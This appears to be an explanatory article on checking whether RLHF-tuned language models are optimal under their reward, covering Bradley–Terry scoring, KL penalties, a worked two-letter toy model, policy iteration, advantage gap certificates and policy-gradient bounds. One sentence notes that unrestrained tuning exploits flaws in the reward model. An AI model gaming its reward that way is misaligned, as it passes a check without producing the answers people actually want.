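# Checking whether language models tuned against a reward model are locally optimal

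## What does it mean that a tuned language model cannot be improved under its reward?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. It writes by drawing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model to predict very large amounts of text, then tune it to answer questions in a way that people like. A common tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers, a second network learns from the comparisons to score answers, and an optimisation procedure changes the language model's weights so that its answers score higher.

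At some point the score stops rising. Saying that the model is then as good as this score can make it could mean at least four things. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and a model can satisfy one while badly failing another.

### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on roughly ten thousand example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect human rankings of competing answers (for about 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT) and use them to train the reward model, a network that scores answers. Finally, they tune the language model against the reward model (on 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT).

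Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from several models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second, longer answer. In this pairwise form, the example records which answer the person preferred but not by how much.

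To get numbers out of such data, developers assume that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores. When one answer leads by 1, it predicts that people choose that answer 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 2 raises this to 88 percent. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and training adjusts its weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues point out that the comparisons can determine only differences between scores, because adding 10 to the score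 of every answer to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. If one answer scores 0.5 below another and the reward model is right, people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 62 percent of the time.

### Two objectives

For the tuning step it helps to think of the language model as a policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives each possible next token a probability and hence gives each whole answer a probability too. With $\rho$ for the distribution of prompts, the raw objective is the expected reward:

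$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The procedure samples answers, scores them, and nudges the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Done without restraint, this tends to find flaws in the reward model, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before reward tuning. The result is the regularised objective:

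$$J_\beta(\pi) = J(\pi) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the tuned policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the tuned policy and its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, and for any positive $\beta$ a formula gives the best policy in terms of the reference policy and the rewards. Developers tune models both with and without this penalty. Lambert reports that many who adapted RLHF code to train reasoning models have switched it off entirely.

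### One action or many

Theorists describe the task in two ways. One treats the whole answer as a single action that earns a single score, a setup called a contextual bandit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main attraction of this view is that there are no unknown dynamics to explore. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that it doesn't account for the model composing its answer token by token.

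The other description treats each token as a separate action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) set it out formally in *From r to Q*. A state $s$ is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, an action $a$ is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. The only randomness comes from sampling tokens from the policy. The reward model's score is given at the last token, and earlier tokens receive no reward from it, though the KL penalty can apply at each token. Rafailov and colleagues remark that it is odd for developers to learn the reward as if each answer were a single action and then optimise it one token at a time. Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards relative to earlier ones, but Lambert explains that practitioners do not do so here because the score applies to the whole answer.

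What one can check depends on whether a whole answer or each token counts as an action. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and answers are 200 tokens long. If a whole answer is one action, each prompt offers $10^{1000}$ actions, and verifying that none of them beats the policy's average proves that the policy is the best possible for that prompt. If each token is an action, there are 100,000 alternatives at each of 200 states along a given answer, or 20 million in all. That is many but not impossibly many to check, though it is less obvious what the smaller check establishes.

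The token view also supplies the two quantities on which most of the theory rests. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected final score from state $s$ when the policy writes the rest. The advantage of a token is the amount by which writing it changes the value, if the policy writes everything after it:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s\,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $s\,a$ is the text $s$ followed by the token $a$. (Once the answer is complete, its value is just its score.) Averaged over the policy's own choices at a state, the advantages come to zero, so if some token the policy might write has a negative advantage, another must have a positive one.

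The optimality gap is the best achievable value of the objective minus the policy's value, which is $J^* - J(\pi)$ for the raw objective and $J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi)$ for the regularised one. The arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores cancels because both values are averages over the same prompts. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) bounds the regularised gap. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses both gaps, on the grounds that developers often compare their policy with the best regularised one but care only about the unregularised result.

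### A model with two letters

A toy case that we can work out by hand illustrates all of this. There is one prompt, and each answer is two letters, each either a or b. The policy writes a with probability 0.99 at every step, regardless of what came before.

| Answer | Reward | Probability under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5 | 0.9801 |
| ab | 0.4 | 0.0099 |
| ba | 0 | 0.0099 |
| bb | 1 | 0.0001 |

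The expected reward is about 0.494. A policy that always wrote bb would get 1, so the optimality gap is about 0.506. The values and advantages are these:

| Text so far | Value | Advantage of a | Advantage of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.494 | +0.005 | −0.484 |
| a | 0.499 | +0.001 | −0.099 |
| b | 0.010 | −0.010 | +0.990 |

At the start, b looks like a very poor choice because this policy nearly always follows it with a and gets no reward. Starting with b is good only for a policy that will write another b next.

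### Four claims

Suppose now that the network behind this policy has a single weight $p$, the probability of writing a, which applies at both steps. The expected reward works out as

$$J(p) = 1.1p^2 - 1.6p + 1.$$

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the objective is zero, so small changes to the weights leave the objective unchanged to first order. The curve has one at $p = 8/11$, where the expected reward is 0.418, the lowest this network can produce. A stationary point can therefore be the worst possible policy, although a procedure that follows the gradient upward would get stuck at this one only if it started exactly there. When the weights have limits, as $p$ does, the textbook *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) extends the definition to points where no permitted direction increases the objective to first order. In general, the textbook proves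 only that policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that most RLHF uses, converge to a stationary point.

A local optimum in the weights is a setting that no small change of the weights improves. The setting $p = 1$, always writing a, is one. Its expected reward is 0.5, and lowering $p$ slightly reduces that reward. Training that starts from 0.99 and climbs the gradient will move toward $p = 1$. The global optimum, the policy that no other policy in the class beats, is $p = 0$, with an expected reward of 1. To reach it from $p = 1$ by gradual changes, the network would have to pass through the lowest point of the reward curve.

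The one-token test applies to token choices, not weights. A policy passes if changing any single token, then letting the policy continue, would not raise the value, meaning that no token has a positive advantage. The policy that always writes a passes at both states it visits. Switching the first letter gives ba, which scores 0, and switching the second gives ab, which scores 0.4. But the policy fails after an initial b, where it would write a and score 0, while writing b would score 1. A test result therefore has to specify which states were tested. The original policy, which writes b 1 percent of the time, strictly speaking fails at every state, but by 0.005 and 0.001 at the two common states and by 0.99 at the rare state after an initial b. A test run only along twenty sampled answers would miss that rare state about four times in five.

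People confuse these claims partly because they coincide, or nearly coincide, in some settings. If the toy network has a separate weight for each letter in each state, turned into probabilities by a softmax, the bad stationary point disappears. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that tabular policies of this kind have no suboptimal stationary points. However, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that the best policy is deterministic, and a softmax produces certainty only as the weights go to infinity. The same paper shows that the gradient for each weight in such a table is proportional to the product of how often the policy visits the state, the token's probability there, and the token's advantage. For the second b in the toy example, this product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0001, so the most valuable correction available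 to this policy has almost no effect on the gradient.

### Optimal for what?

None of the four claims means anything until someone has fixed an objective, a set of prompts and a class of policies.

The same policy with the same rewards can be far from optimal under one objective and nearly optimal under another. If the toy policy is its own reference policy and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy for the regularised objective still writes aa about 98 percent of the time and raises bb only to 1.5 percent, because making a one-in-ten-thousand answer common would increase the penalty by more than the reward. The gap shrinks from 0.506 to about 0.006.

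Both objectives are averages over prompts drawn from $\rho$, so a result about them doesn't cover prompts that $\rho$ leaves out. For example, Lambert describes the final stage of training Tülu 3, an open model, as reinforcement learning on about ten thousand math prompts, with automatic answer checks instead of a reward model. A proof that this stage had reached its optimum would apply only to math prompts, however well the model performed on others.

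The class of policies matters because a network may be unable to produce the policy we want. If the best answer had been ab, the network with a single weight could have written it at most a quarter of the time, at $p = 0.5$. A gap measured against the policies that network can produce would then be much smaller than one measured against all conceivable policies, so a small gap of the first kind might reflect only the network's limits.

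### Certificates and refutations

A certificate is a computable upper bound on the optimality gap. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word in a related way, for quantities built from the difference between an optimistic and a conservative estimate of value. If the optimistic estimate is at least the best achievable value, and the conservative estimate is at most the policy's own value, then the gap cannot exceed the difference between the two estimates.

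A certificate can be valid but too loose to be useful. If the designer of the toy reward model guarantees that no score exceeds 1, the gap is at most 1 − 0.494 = 0.506. This bound equals the true gap because bb scores exactly 1. If bb had scored only 0.6, the bound would still be 0.506, but the true gap would be 0.106. Bradley–Terry scores have no built-in upper limit, so even this crude bound needs an extra assumption for an ordinary reward model.

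A better policy or a better answer refutes a claim of optimality, and it is far easier to verify than the claim itself. In the toy example, giving bb to the reward model and getting a score of 1 shows that the policy is not optimal for the raw objective. But such an example may be hard to find, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. A thousand answers sampled from the toy policy would contain no bb about nine times in ten.

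A refutation also applies only to the specific claim it addresses. The answer bb does not refute the claim that always writing a is a local optimum in the weight $p$, because the policy that writes bb is far from the policy that always writes a. It also does not refute the optimality of a policy tuned on the regularised objective with $\beta$ at 0.1, because the optimum of that objective mostly writes aa anyway. Refuting optimality there requires a whole policy that scores higher after the penalty is subtracted.

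## What does dynamic programming guarantee when there are finitely many states?

To prove that a policy is optimal, one must show that no other policy is better, whereas a single better answer is enough to refute the claim. Dynamic programming makes such a proof possible by comparing single choices instead of whole policies. Its classical theorems concern Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. In these processes, the policy picks an action at each state, and the action determines, perhaps with some randomness, a reward and the next state. Text generation with a limit of $H$ tokens per answer is such a process, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of limited length.

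Most of the literature also discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step, which keeps the total reward finite in processes that never end. Text needs no discount, and several of the theorems are simpler without one.

### The Bellman equation

Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value that any policy can achieve from state $s$. For a complete answer this is just the score. For unfinished text it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

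$$V^*(s) = \max_a V^*(s\,a).$$

*Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, 2013) gives the general form of the equation, which adds the immediate reward, applies the discount and averages over the possible next states. For text, we can solve the equation by working backwards from the complete answers. In the two-letter example, the best continuation after a is another a, worth 0.5, and after b it is another b, worth 1, so the best value at the start is 1. A policy that always writes a token leading to the highest $V^*$ is optimal.

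The equation can also verify a guessed solution. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) describes benchmark tasks that come with a value function, a policy and a proof that both are optimal. The proof uses the Bellman residual, which measures how far the proposed values are from satisfying the equation for each state and action. For text, the proposed values must match the scores on complete answers, no token may raise the value, and the tokens that the policy writes must leave it unchanged. The paper checks its own conditions analytically where possible, and otherwise numerically on a declared set of states with a stated tolerance. The numerical check is weaker because it doesn't cover states outside that set.

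An upper bound on the best value needs only some of these conditions. If a function $U$ is at least the score on every complete answer and never rises when a token is added, then $U$ at the prompt is at least the score of every possible answer. In the toy example, the constant 1 is such a function. For a real reward model, the difficulty is finding a $U$ that is close to the true maximum and verifying that it never rises when a token is added to any text.

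### What the one-token test proves

Take an answer written by some other policy $\pi'$, and track how the value under $\pi$ changes as the answer grows. Each token changes it by that token's advantage. The value starts at $V^\pi(x)$ and ends at the score $r(x,y)$, so the advantages must add up to the difference. Averaging over prompts and over the answers of $\pi'$ gives the performance difference lemma:

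$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the answer's length, $a_t$ its $t$-th token and $s_t$ the text before that token. The advantages are those of $\pi$, but the states and tokens come from $\pi'$. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Projected Policy Gradient for Any Constant Step Sizes*, state the discounted version, with a weighted average over states in place of the sum. Ju and Lan (2024), in *Strongly-Polynomial Time and Validation Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, call the lemma striking because it is exact for any two policies, however different they are.

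The toy example confirms this. Under the original policy, the first b has an advantage of −0.484 and the second has +0.990. Their sum, 0.506, is how much better a policy that always writes bb does than the original.

Suppose that $\pi$ passes the one-token test at every state, so that no token has a positive advantage. Every term in the sum is then zero or negative, whatever $\pi'$ is, so no policy has a higher expected reward than $\pi$. This includes policies that differ from $\pi$ in every token and policies that the network could not represent, even though the test covers only single-token changes. Conversely, if some token has a positive advantage at some state, then writing it there raises the value of that state. A policy therefore passes the test at every state exactly when it is optimal from every state.

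The proof fails if the test covers only the states that $\pi$ visits, because the lemma uses the advantages at the states that the rival visits. If $\pi$ always writes a, a rival that writes bb gets −0.5 for the first letter and +1 for the second, but $\pi$ never reaches the state where the +1 occurs.

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes the same weakness in training. Improving a policy at states it rarely visits barely changes the expected reward from the usual starting states, even when a near-optimal policy needs those improvements. One example is a chain of states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. For a chain of length 50, a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps on average to reach the goal. Until it does, the samples provide no evidence that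 one action is better than another.

Their remedy is to start some runs from a broader distribution of states. This is easy to implement with a language model, which can continue any partial answer it is given. Choosing partial answers that a better policy would write is much harder, because nobody has that policy.

### Policy iteration on the two-letter model

If a policy fails the test, one can improve it by choosing any of the states where some token has a positive advantage and switching to the token with the highest advantage there. By the policy improvement theorem, the new policy's value is at least as high as the old one's at every state and higher at one or more. This follows from the performance difference lemma, because the new policy's choices have a non-negative average advantage under the old policy at every state.

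Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, repeats this step. Each round computes the current policy's value at every state, then switches to the best token wherever that is an improvement. The procedure stops when a round changes nothing. It must stop, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and the values never fall, so it cannot return to a policy it has left. When it stops, no token has a positive advantage at any state, so the final policy is optimal.

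Here is the whole run from the policy that always writes a:

| Policy | First letter | Letter after a | Letter after b | Expected reward | Positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | a | a | a | 0.5 | b after b: +1 |
| After round 1 | a | a | b | 0.5 | b at the start: +0.5 |
| After round 2 | b | a | b | 1 | none |

The third round changes nothing, and the procedure ends with a policy that writes bb.

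The first round did not raise the expected reward. It corrected a choice at a state that the policy never visited, and b became the better first letter only after that correction. This is consistent with the improvement theorem, which guarantees a strict gain at some state but not necessarily at the prompt. Someone who checked only the visited states before the first round would have found advantages for b of −0.5 at the start and −0.1 after a, so the policy would have passed the check while earning half the achievable reward.

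The guarantee also depends on exact values. Kakade and Langford quote a bound showing that if the estimated values are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value in every state can be worse than the old policy by as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For text, each token can lose up to $2\varepsilon$, so estimates that are off by 0.01 could lower the reward of a 200-token answer by up to 4 points.

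### How many rounds it takes

"Finitely many" could still mean as many rounds as there are policies. Ye (2011), in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial*, proved a far better bound for any fixed discount factor. Strongly polynomial means that the number of arithmetic operations grows at most polynomially with the number of states and actions and doesn't depend on the size or precision of the rewards. With $n$ states and $m$ state-action pairs in total, Ye's bound on the number of rounds is

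$$(m-n)\left\lceil \frac{n}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{n^2}{1-\gamma}\right\rceil.$$

Scherrer later reduced the expression in the brackets to $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. For 1,000 states with ten actions each and $\gamma = 0.9$, Ye's formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5 billion rounds, and Scherrer's gives 216,000. Actual runs are usually much shorter. Ju and Lan ran policy iteration on a 20-by-20 grid with traps and a target, and it needed eight or nine rounds.

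Both bounds grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and for policy iteration this partly reflects how slow the procedure can be. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) constructs processes with no randomness and at most two actions per state on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. The successive policies follow the pattern of a binary counter going up by one each time, so the procedure goes through a huge number of slightly better policies before it reaches the best one.

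A method that switches only the state with the largest advantage, then recomputes all values, avoids this. Post and Ye (2015) proved in *The Simplex Method is Strongly Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that when transitions are deterministic, the method takes at most on the order of $n^3m^2\log^2 n$ rounds, whatever the discount.

Zhong and Ye's construction relies on cycles, which text cannot contain because every token makes it longer. So although text has deterministic transitions and no discount, like the bad cases, policy iteration finds an optimal policy in at most $H$ rounds, and one more round confirms it. After the first round, every choice of a final token is correct, since it depends only on the scores. After the second, every choice with at most two tokens to go is correct, and so on. The obstacle for language models is that each round has to visit every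 possible text, which no computer can do.

Liu and colleagues show that projected policy gradient, which applies gradient training to a table of probabilities, turns into policy iteration as its step size grows. They also show that, with exact values, it reaches an optimal policy after finitely many steps at any constant step size.

### Value iteration and Q-learning

Value iteration updates the values directly, without evaluating a policy. It starts from any guess and repeatedly replaces the value of each state with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. With a discount, this operation is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ at every state, after one step they differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the discount shrinks every difference and taking a maximum cannot enlarge it. The operation leaves $V^*$ unchanged, so the largest error at any state shrinks by at least a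 factor of $\gamma$ per step. The error becomes a hundred times smaller after at most 44 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 4,600 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

Without a discount, the factor is 1 and this argument gives no guarantee. A simpler argument works for text. If the procedure starts with the correct scores for complete answers, each step extends the correct values back by one token, so they reach the prompt after $H$ steps.

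Both procedures need access to every state. Q-learning instead learns from samples, and keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for the best value achievable after writing token $a$ in state $s$. Each time it tries that token, it updates the entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha \max_{a'} Q(s\,a,a'),$$

with the score in place of the maximum if the answer is complete. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves.

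The standard theorem guarantees that the table converges to the correct values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. It also assumes bounded rewards and step sizes that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly (their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite). Repeated tries average out randomness. Text generation has no randomness once the token is chosen, so a finite number of tries could suffice. The learner would still have to try every token in every state, because an answer it never tries, such as bb if it always writes a, might have any score.

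The theorem describes only the limit, so it gives no rule for when to stop. Ju and Lan observe that people usually judge the results of such methods against other algorithms, a human baseline or a threshold chosen in advance, "with no certificate of optimality." Linear programming solvers, by contrast, report a bound on how far the current solution is from the best one.

### The advantage gap function

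Ju and Lan's substitute is a number for each state that measures how badly the policy fails the one-token test there. They work with discounted costs, which the policy should minimise, and allow a convex penalty $h$ on the policy's probabilities. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$, with penalties included. For any distribution $p$ over the actions at $s$, they define

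$$\psi^\pi(s,p) = \sum_a p(a)\,Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s) + h^{p}(s) - h^{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}(s), \qquad g^\pi(s) = \max_p\{-\psi^\pi(s,p)\}.$$

The advantage gap function $g^\pi(s)$ is the most that $\pi$ could save by choosing differently at $s$ once and then continuing as before. Without a penalty, putting all the probability on one action achieves the maximum. In terms of rewards this gives

$$g^\pi(s) = \max_a A^\pi(s,a).$$

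It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy passes the one-token test at $s$. Ju and Lan prove that it bounds the optimality gap from both sides, which in terms of rewards reads

$$g^\pi(s) \;\le\; V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s'} g^\pi(s').$$

The proof applies the performance difference lemma twice. In the discounted lemma, the difference in value is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times an average of advantages, with each state weighted by the share of discounted time the rival spends there.

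The lower bound comes from a rival that makes the best one-step choice at every state. All the advantages in the average are then non-negative. The starting state $s$ has a weight of at least $1-\gamma$, because the rival starts there. So the rival gains at least $g^\pi(s)$, and the best policy gains at least as much.

For the upper bound, let the rival be the best policy. Its advantage at each state is at most the value of $g^\pi$ at that state, so its average advantage is at most the maximum of $g^\pi$ over all states.

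Without a penalty, the upper bound also follows from the contraction property, because one step of value iteration changes $V^\pi$ by exactly $g^\pi$. Scherrer called this quantity the maximal advantage in an earlier paper. Ju and Lan's contribution is to use it as a measure of optimality, allow penalties, and develop a theory of how to estimate it.

They also stress that their bound holds at each state separately. Most guarantees for policy gradient methods bound an average gap, weighted by how often the best policy visits each state. This average can be small even when the gap at a rarely visited state is large. If the best policy spends 1 percent of its time in some state, the gap there could be 10 while the average gap is only 0.1.

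### The bound for answers of at most H tokens

For text, the undiscounted lemma gives the same result with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\pi^*$ for the best policy,

$$g^\pi(x) \;\le\; V^*(x) - V^\pi(x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g^\pi(s_t)\Big] \;\le\; H\,\max_s g^\pi(s).$$

The lower bound holds because a policy could change its first token and then continue as $\pi$. The upper bound holds because the best policy writes at most $H$ tokens, each with an advantage no larger than $g^\pi$ at that point. Averaging over prompts gives a bound on $J^* - J(\pi)$, which serves as a certificate if one can compute or bound the maximum over all states.

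The factor $H$ is needed because small one-token gains can add up over an answer. Suppose the reward is 0.005 for every b in a 200-letter answer, and the policy always writes a. Changing any one letter to b gains 0.005, so changing all of them gains 1. A one-token test that ignored advantages up to 0.005 would pass this policy at every state, even though people would prefer the best answer to the policy's answer 73 percent of the time if the reward model were right. Certifying a gap of at most 0.5 for answers of this length would require showing that no token in any state has an advantage above 0.0025.

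The bounds are loose in the two-letter example. The original policy has its largest advantage, 0.99, after an initial b, so the upper bound is 1.98. The lower bound at the prompt is 0.005, and the true gap is 0.506.

### Estimating the gap from samples

Ju and Lan show how to estimate both the policy's value and the gap function when they can't be computed exactly. One version reuses the samples from training to estimate averages over all the policies that training went through, with an error on the order of $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ training steps. The other draws $N$ fresh samples to evaluate one finished policy, which may come from any algorithm, and has an error on the order of $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the noise is well behaved and the bias is small, this second error depends on the number of states only through its logarithm.

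However, each of the $N$ samples must supply an estimate for every action in every state. For a language model, estimating an advantage means adding the token, letting the policy finish the answer several times and averaging the scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1, a standard error of 0.0025 takes 160,000 completions per token. A 200-token answer has 20 million alternative tokens, so testing them all would take about three trillion completions and cover only the states along that answer.

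In small problems the method is practical. On the 20-by-20 grid with exact values, Ju and Lan used the gap function to detect when each algorithm had found an optimal policy. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, had not found one after 20,000 iterations. They then estimated the bounds from samples. The table shows the resulting intervals for the best achievable cost, where the upper end is the cost of the trained policy itself:

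| Discount factor | Exact interval | Interval estimated from fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.070 to 5.169 | 4.830 to 5.161 |
| 0.99 | 20.756 to 25.039 | 7.303 to 23.325 |

At 0.9 the estimated interval is still narrow enough to be informative. At 0.99 the estimated interval is almost four times as wide as the exact one, yet it lies entirely below the policy's true cost.

Even these intervals rely on a shortcut, because Ju and Lan averaged the gap function over starting states instead of taking the maximum over all states. This gives tighter bounds that are not always valid. The shortcut caused no invalid bounds in their tests of the version that reuses training samples. But for the toy policy that always writes a, with the prompt as the only starting state, it would put the gap at zero, when the true gap is 0.5.

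When the discount factor is close to 1 and the interval is wide, Ju and Lan suggest using only the interval's upper end to measure performance. Doing so shows how well the policy performs but does not bound how much better it could be. For text, the factor $H$ reaches 100 when answers can be 100 tokens long, which matches $1/(1-\gamma)$ at a discount factor of 0.99.

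## When does a vanishing policy gradient imply a near-optimal policy?

Estimating the advantage of every token in every state takes too much computation for a language model, but policy gradient methods already estimate the gradient of the objective at each update. Progress slows as this gradient shrinks. In general, a zero gradient shows only that the policy is a stationary point, which can be the worst policy a network can produce. For policies stored as tables, however, some theorems use a small gradient to bound the optimality gap.

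### Why tables are different

Suppose the two-letter model has a table with three entries: the probability $p$ of writing a first, the probability $q$ of a after an initial a, and the probability $u$ of a after an initial b. Its expected reward is

$$J = p\,(0.4 + 0.1q) + (1-p)(1-u).$$

This function is not concave, so we can't use concavity to conclude that every stationary point is a global maximum. If it were concave, a policy halfway between two others would earn at least their average. Always writing a earns 0.5, and the best policy, which has $p=0$, $q=1$ and $u=0$ and writes bb, earns 1. The policy halfway between them earns 0.5, less than their average of 0.75. The policy a quarter of the way from always writing a to the best policy earns only 0.44, so the reward first falls along the straight line between them.

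Unlike a network with one shared weight, a table also allows the route that policy iteration took, which is to lower $u$ first and then $p$. Lowering $u$ doesn't change the reward while the policy never writes an initial b, and lowering $p$ then raises the reward throughout. This works because each state has its own entries, so a correction at one state doesn't spoil the choices at another.

But gradient ascent would not find the route from the policy that always writes a. Lowering $u$ there has no effect on the reward, and lowering $p$ reduces it, so this policy is also a stationary point of the table, with a gap of 0.5. If some training runs started from an initial b, lowering $u$ would immediately raise the reward. The theorems about tables therefore depend on where training runs start.

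### The gradient domination lemma

The central result in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* concerns discounted processes and tables whose entries are the action probabilities themselves. It uses two distributions of starting states: $\rho$, under which we want the policy to do well, and $\mu$, from which training runs start. For every policy $\pi$,

$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\left\|\frac{d_\rho^{\pi^*}}{d_\mu^{\pi}}\right\|_\infty G(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left\|\frac{d_\rho^{\pi^*}}{\mu}\right\|_\infty G(\pi), \qquad G(\pi)=\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^\top\nabla_\pi V^\pi(\mu).$$

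The left side is the optimality gap, averaged over starting states drawn from $\rho$. The distribution $d_\rho^{\pi^*}$ gives the share of discounted time that the best policy $\pi^*$ spends in each state starting from $\rho$, and $d_\mu^\pi$ gives the same for the current policy $\pi$ starting from $\mu$. The double bars with subscript $\infty$ denote the largest ratio over all states.

The vector $\nabla_\pi V^\pi(\mu)$ contains the derivative of the training objective with respect to each entry of the table. Its inner product with $\bar\pi-\pi$ is the rate at which the objective initially changes as the table moves in a straight line from $\pi$ toward another policy $\bar\pi$. $G(\pi)$ is the largest such rate, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a stationary point.

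As with the advantage gap function $g^\pi$, the proof starts from the performance difference lemma, which shows that the optimality gap is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $g^\pi(s)$ over the states that the best policy visits. Nobody knows how often the best policy visits each state, so the proof multiplies and divides by the current policy's visits and takes the largest ratio out of the sum. What is left is

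$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\mu^\pi(s)\,g^\pi(s),$$

which equals $G(\pi)$. So the gradient measures the same one-step improvements as the one-token test, but averages them over the states that the current policy visits.

The second inequality holds because any policy spends at least a share $1-\gamma$ of its discounted time in its starting state. This bound is looser, but its ratio doesn't depend on the current policy, so one constant works throughout training. That constant, the largest value of $d_\rho^{\pi^*}(s)/\mu(s)$, is the mismatch coefficient. Xiao (2022) explains in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* that the coefficient is finite only if training runs can start in every state that the best policy visits. If they start in a uniformly random state, the coefficient is at most the number of states.

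For text, the probability of reaching a state replaces the share of discounted time, and the first inequality holds without a discount. Here is what it gives for the original two-letter policy, which writes a 99 percent of the time and has a true gap of 0.506:

| Where training runs start | $G(\pi)$ | Largest ratio | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the prompt | 0.016 | 100 | 1.58 |
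| Half at the prompt, half after an initial b | 0.503 | 2 | 1.01 |

In the first row, the gradient is small because the policy reaches the state after b only once in a hundred runs. The lemma still holds, but only because the ratio of 100 offsets the small gradient. With that ratio, certifying a gap of at most 0.05 would require $G(\pi)$ to be at most 0.0005.

### How many updates it takes

Standard optimisation theory bounds the number of updates a method needs to reach a small gradient, and the lemma turns this into a bound on the number needed to guarantee a small gap. The table gives the bounds from *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* for $n$ states, $k$ actions, a mismatch coefficient $D$ and a target gap $\varepsilon$, with rewards between 0 and 1. The last column uses 1,000 states, 10 actions, $D = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so values can range from 0 to 10.

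| Method | Sufficient number of updates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent | $64\gamma nkD^2/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$ | $5.8\times10^{15}$ |
| Softmax with a log barrier | $320\,n^2k^2D^2/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$ | $3.2\times10^{20}$ |
| Natural policy gradient | $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ | 2,000 |

All three bounds assume exact gradients, and actual runs may be much faster. For the first two methods, the guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

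Projected gradient ascent adds a multiple of the gradient to the probabilities and then moves the result to the nearest valid table of probabilities. Xiao improved its bound, replacing $\varepsilon^2$ with $\varepsilon$ and $(1-\gamma)^6$ with $(1-\gamma)^5$.

In a softmax table, the derivative for each weight is also multiplied by the action's probability, so the gradient can vanish for a second reason. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action in each state has a tiny gradient, whether those actions are good or bad. The paper proves that plain softmax gradient ascent converges to an optimal policy if training runs can start in every state, but it doesn't give a rate of convergence.

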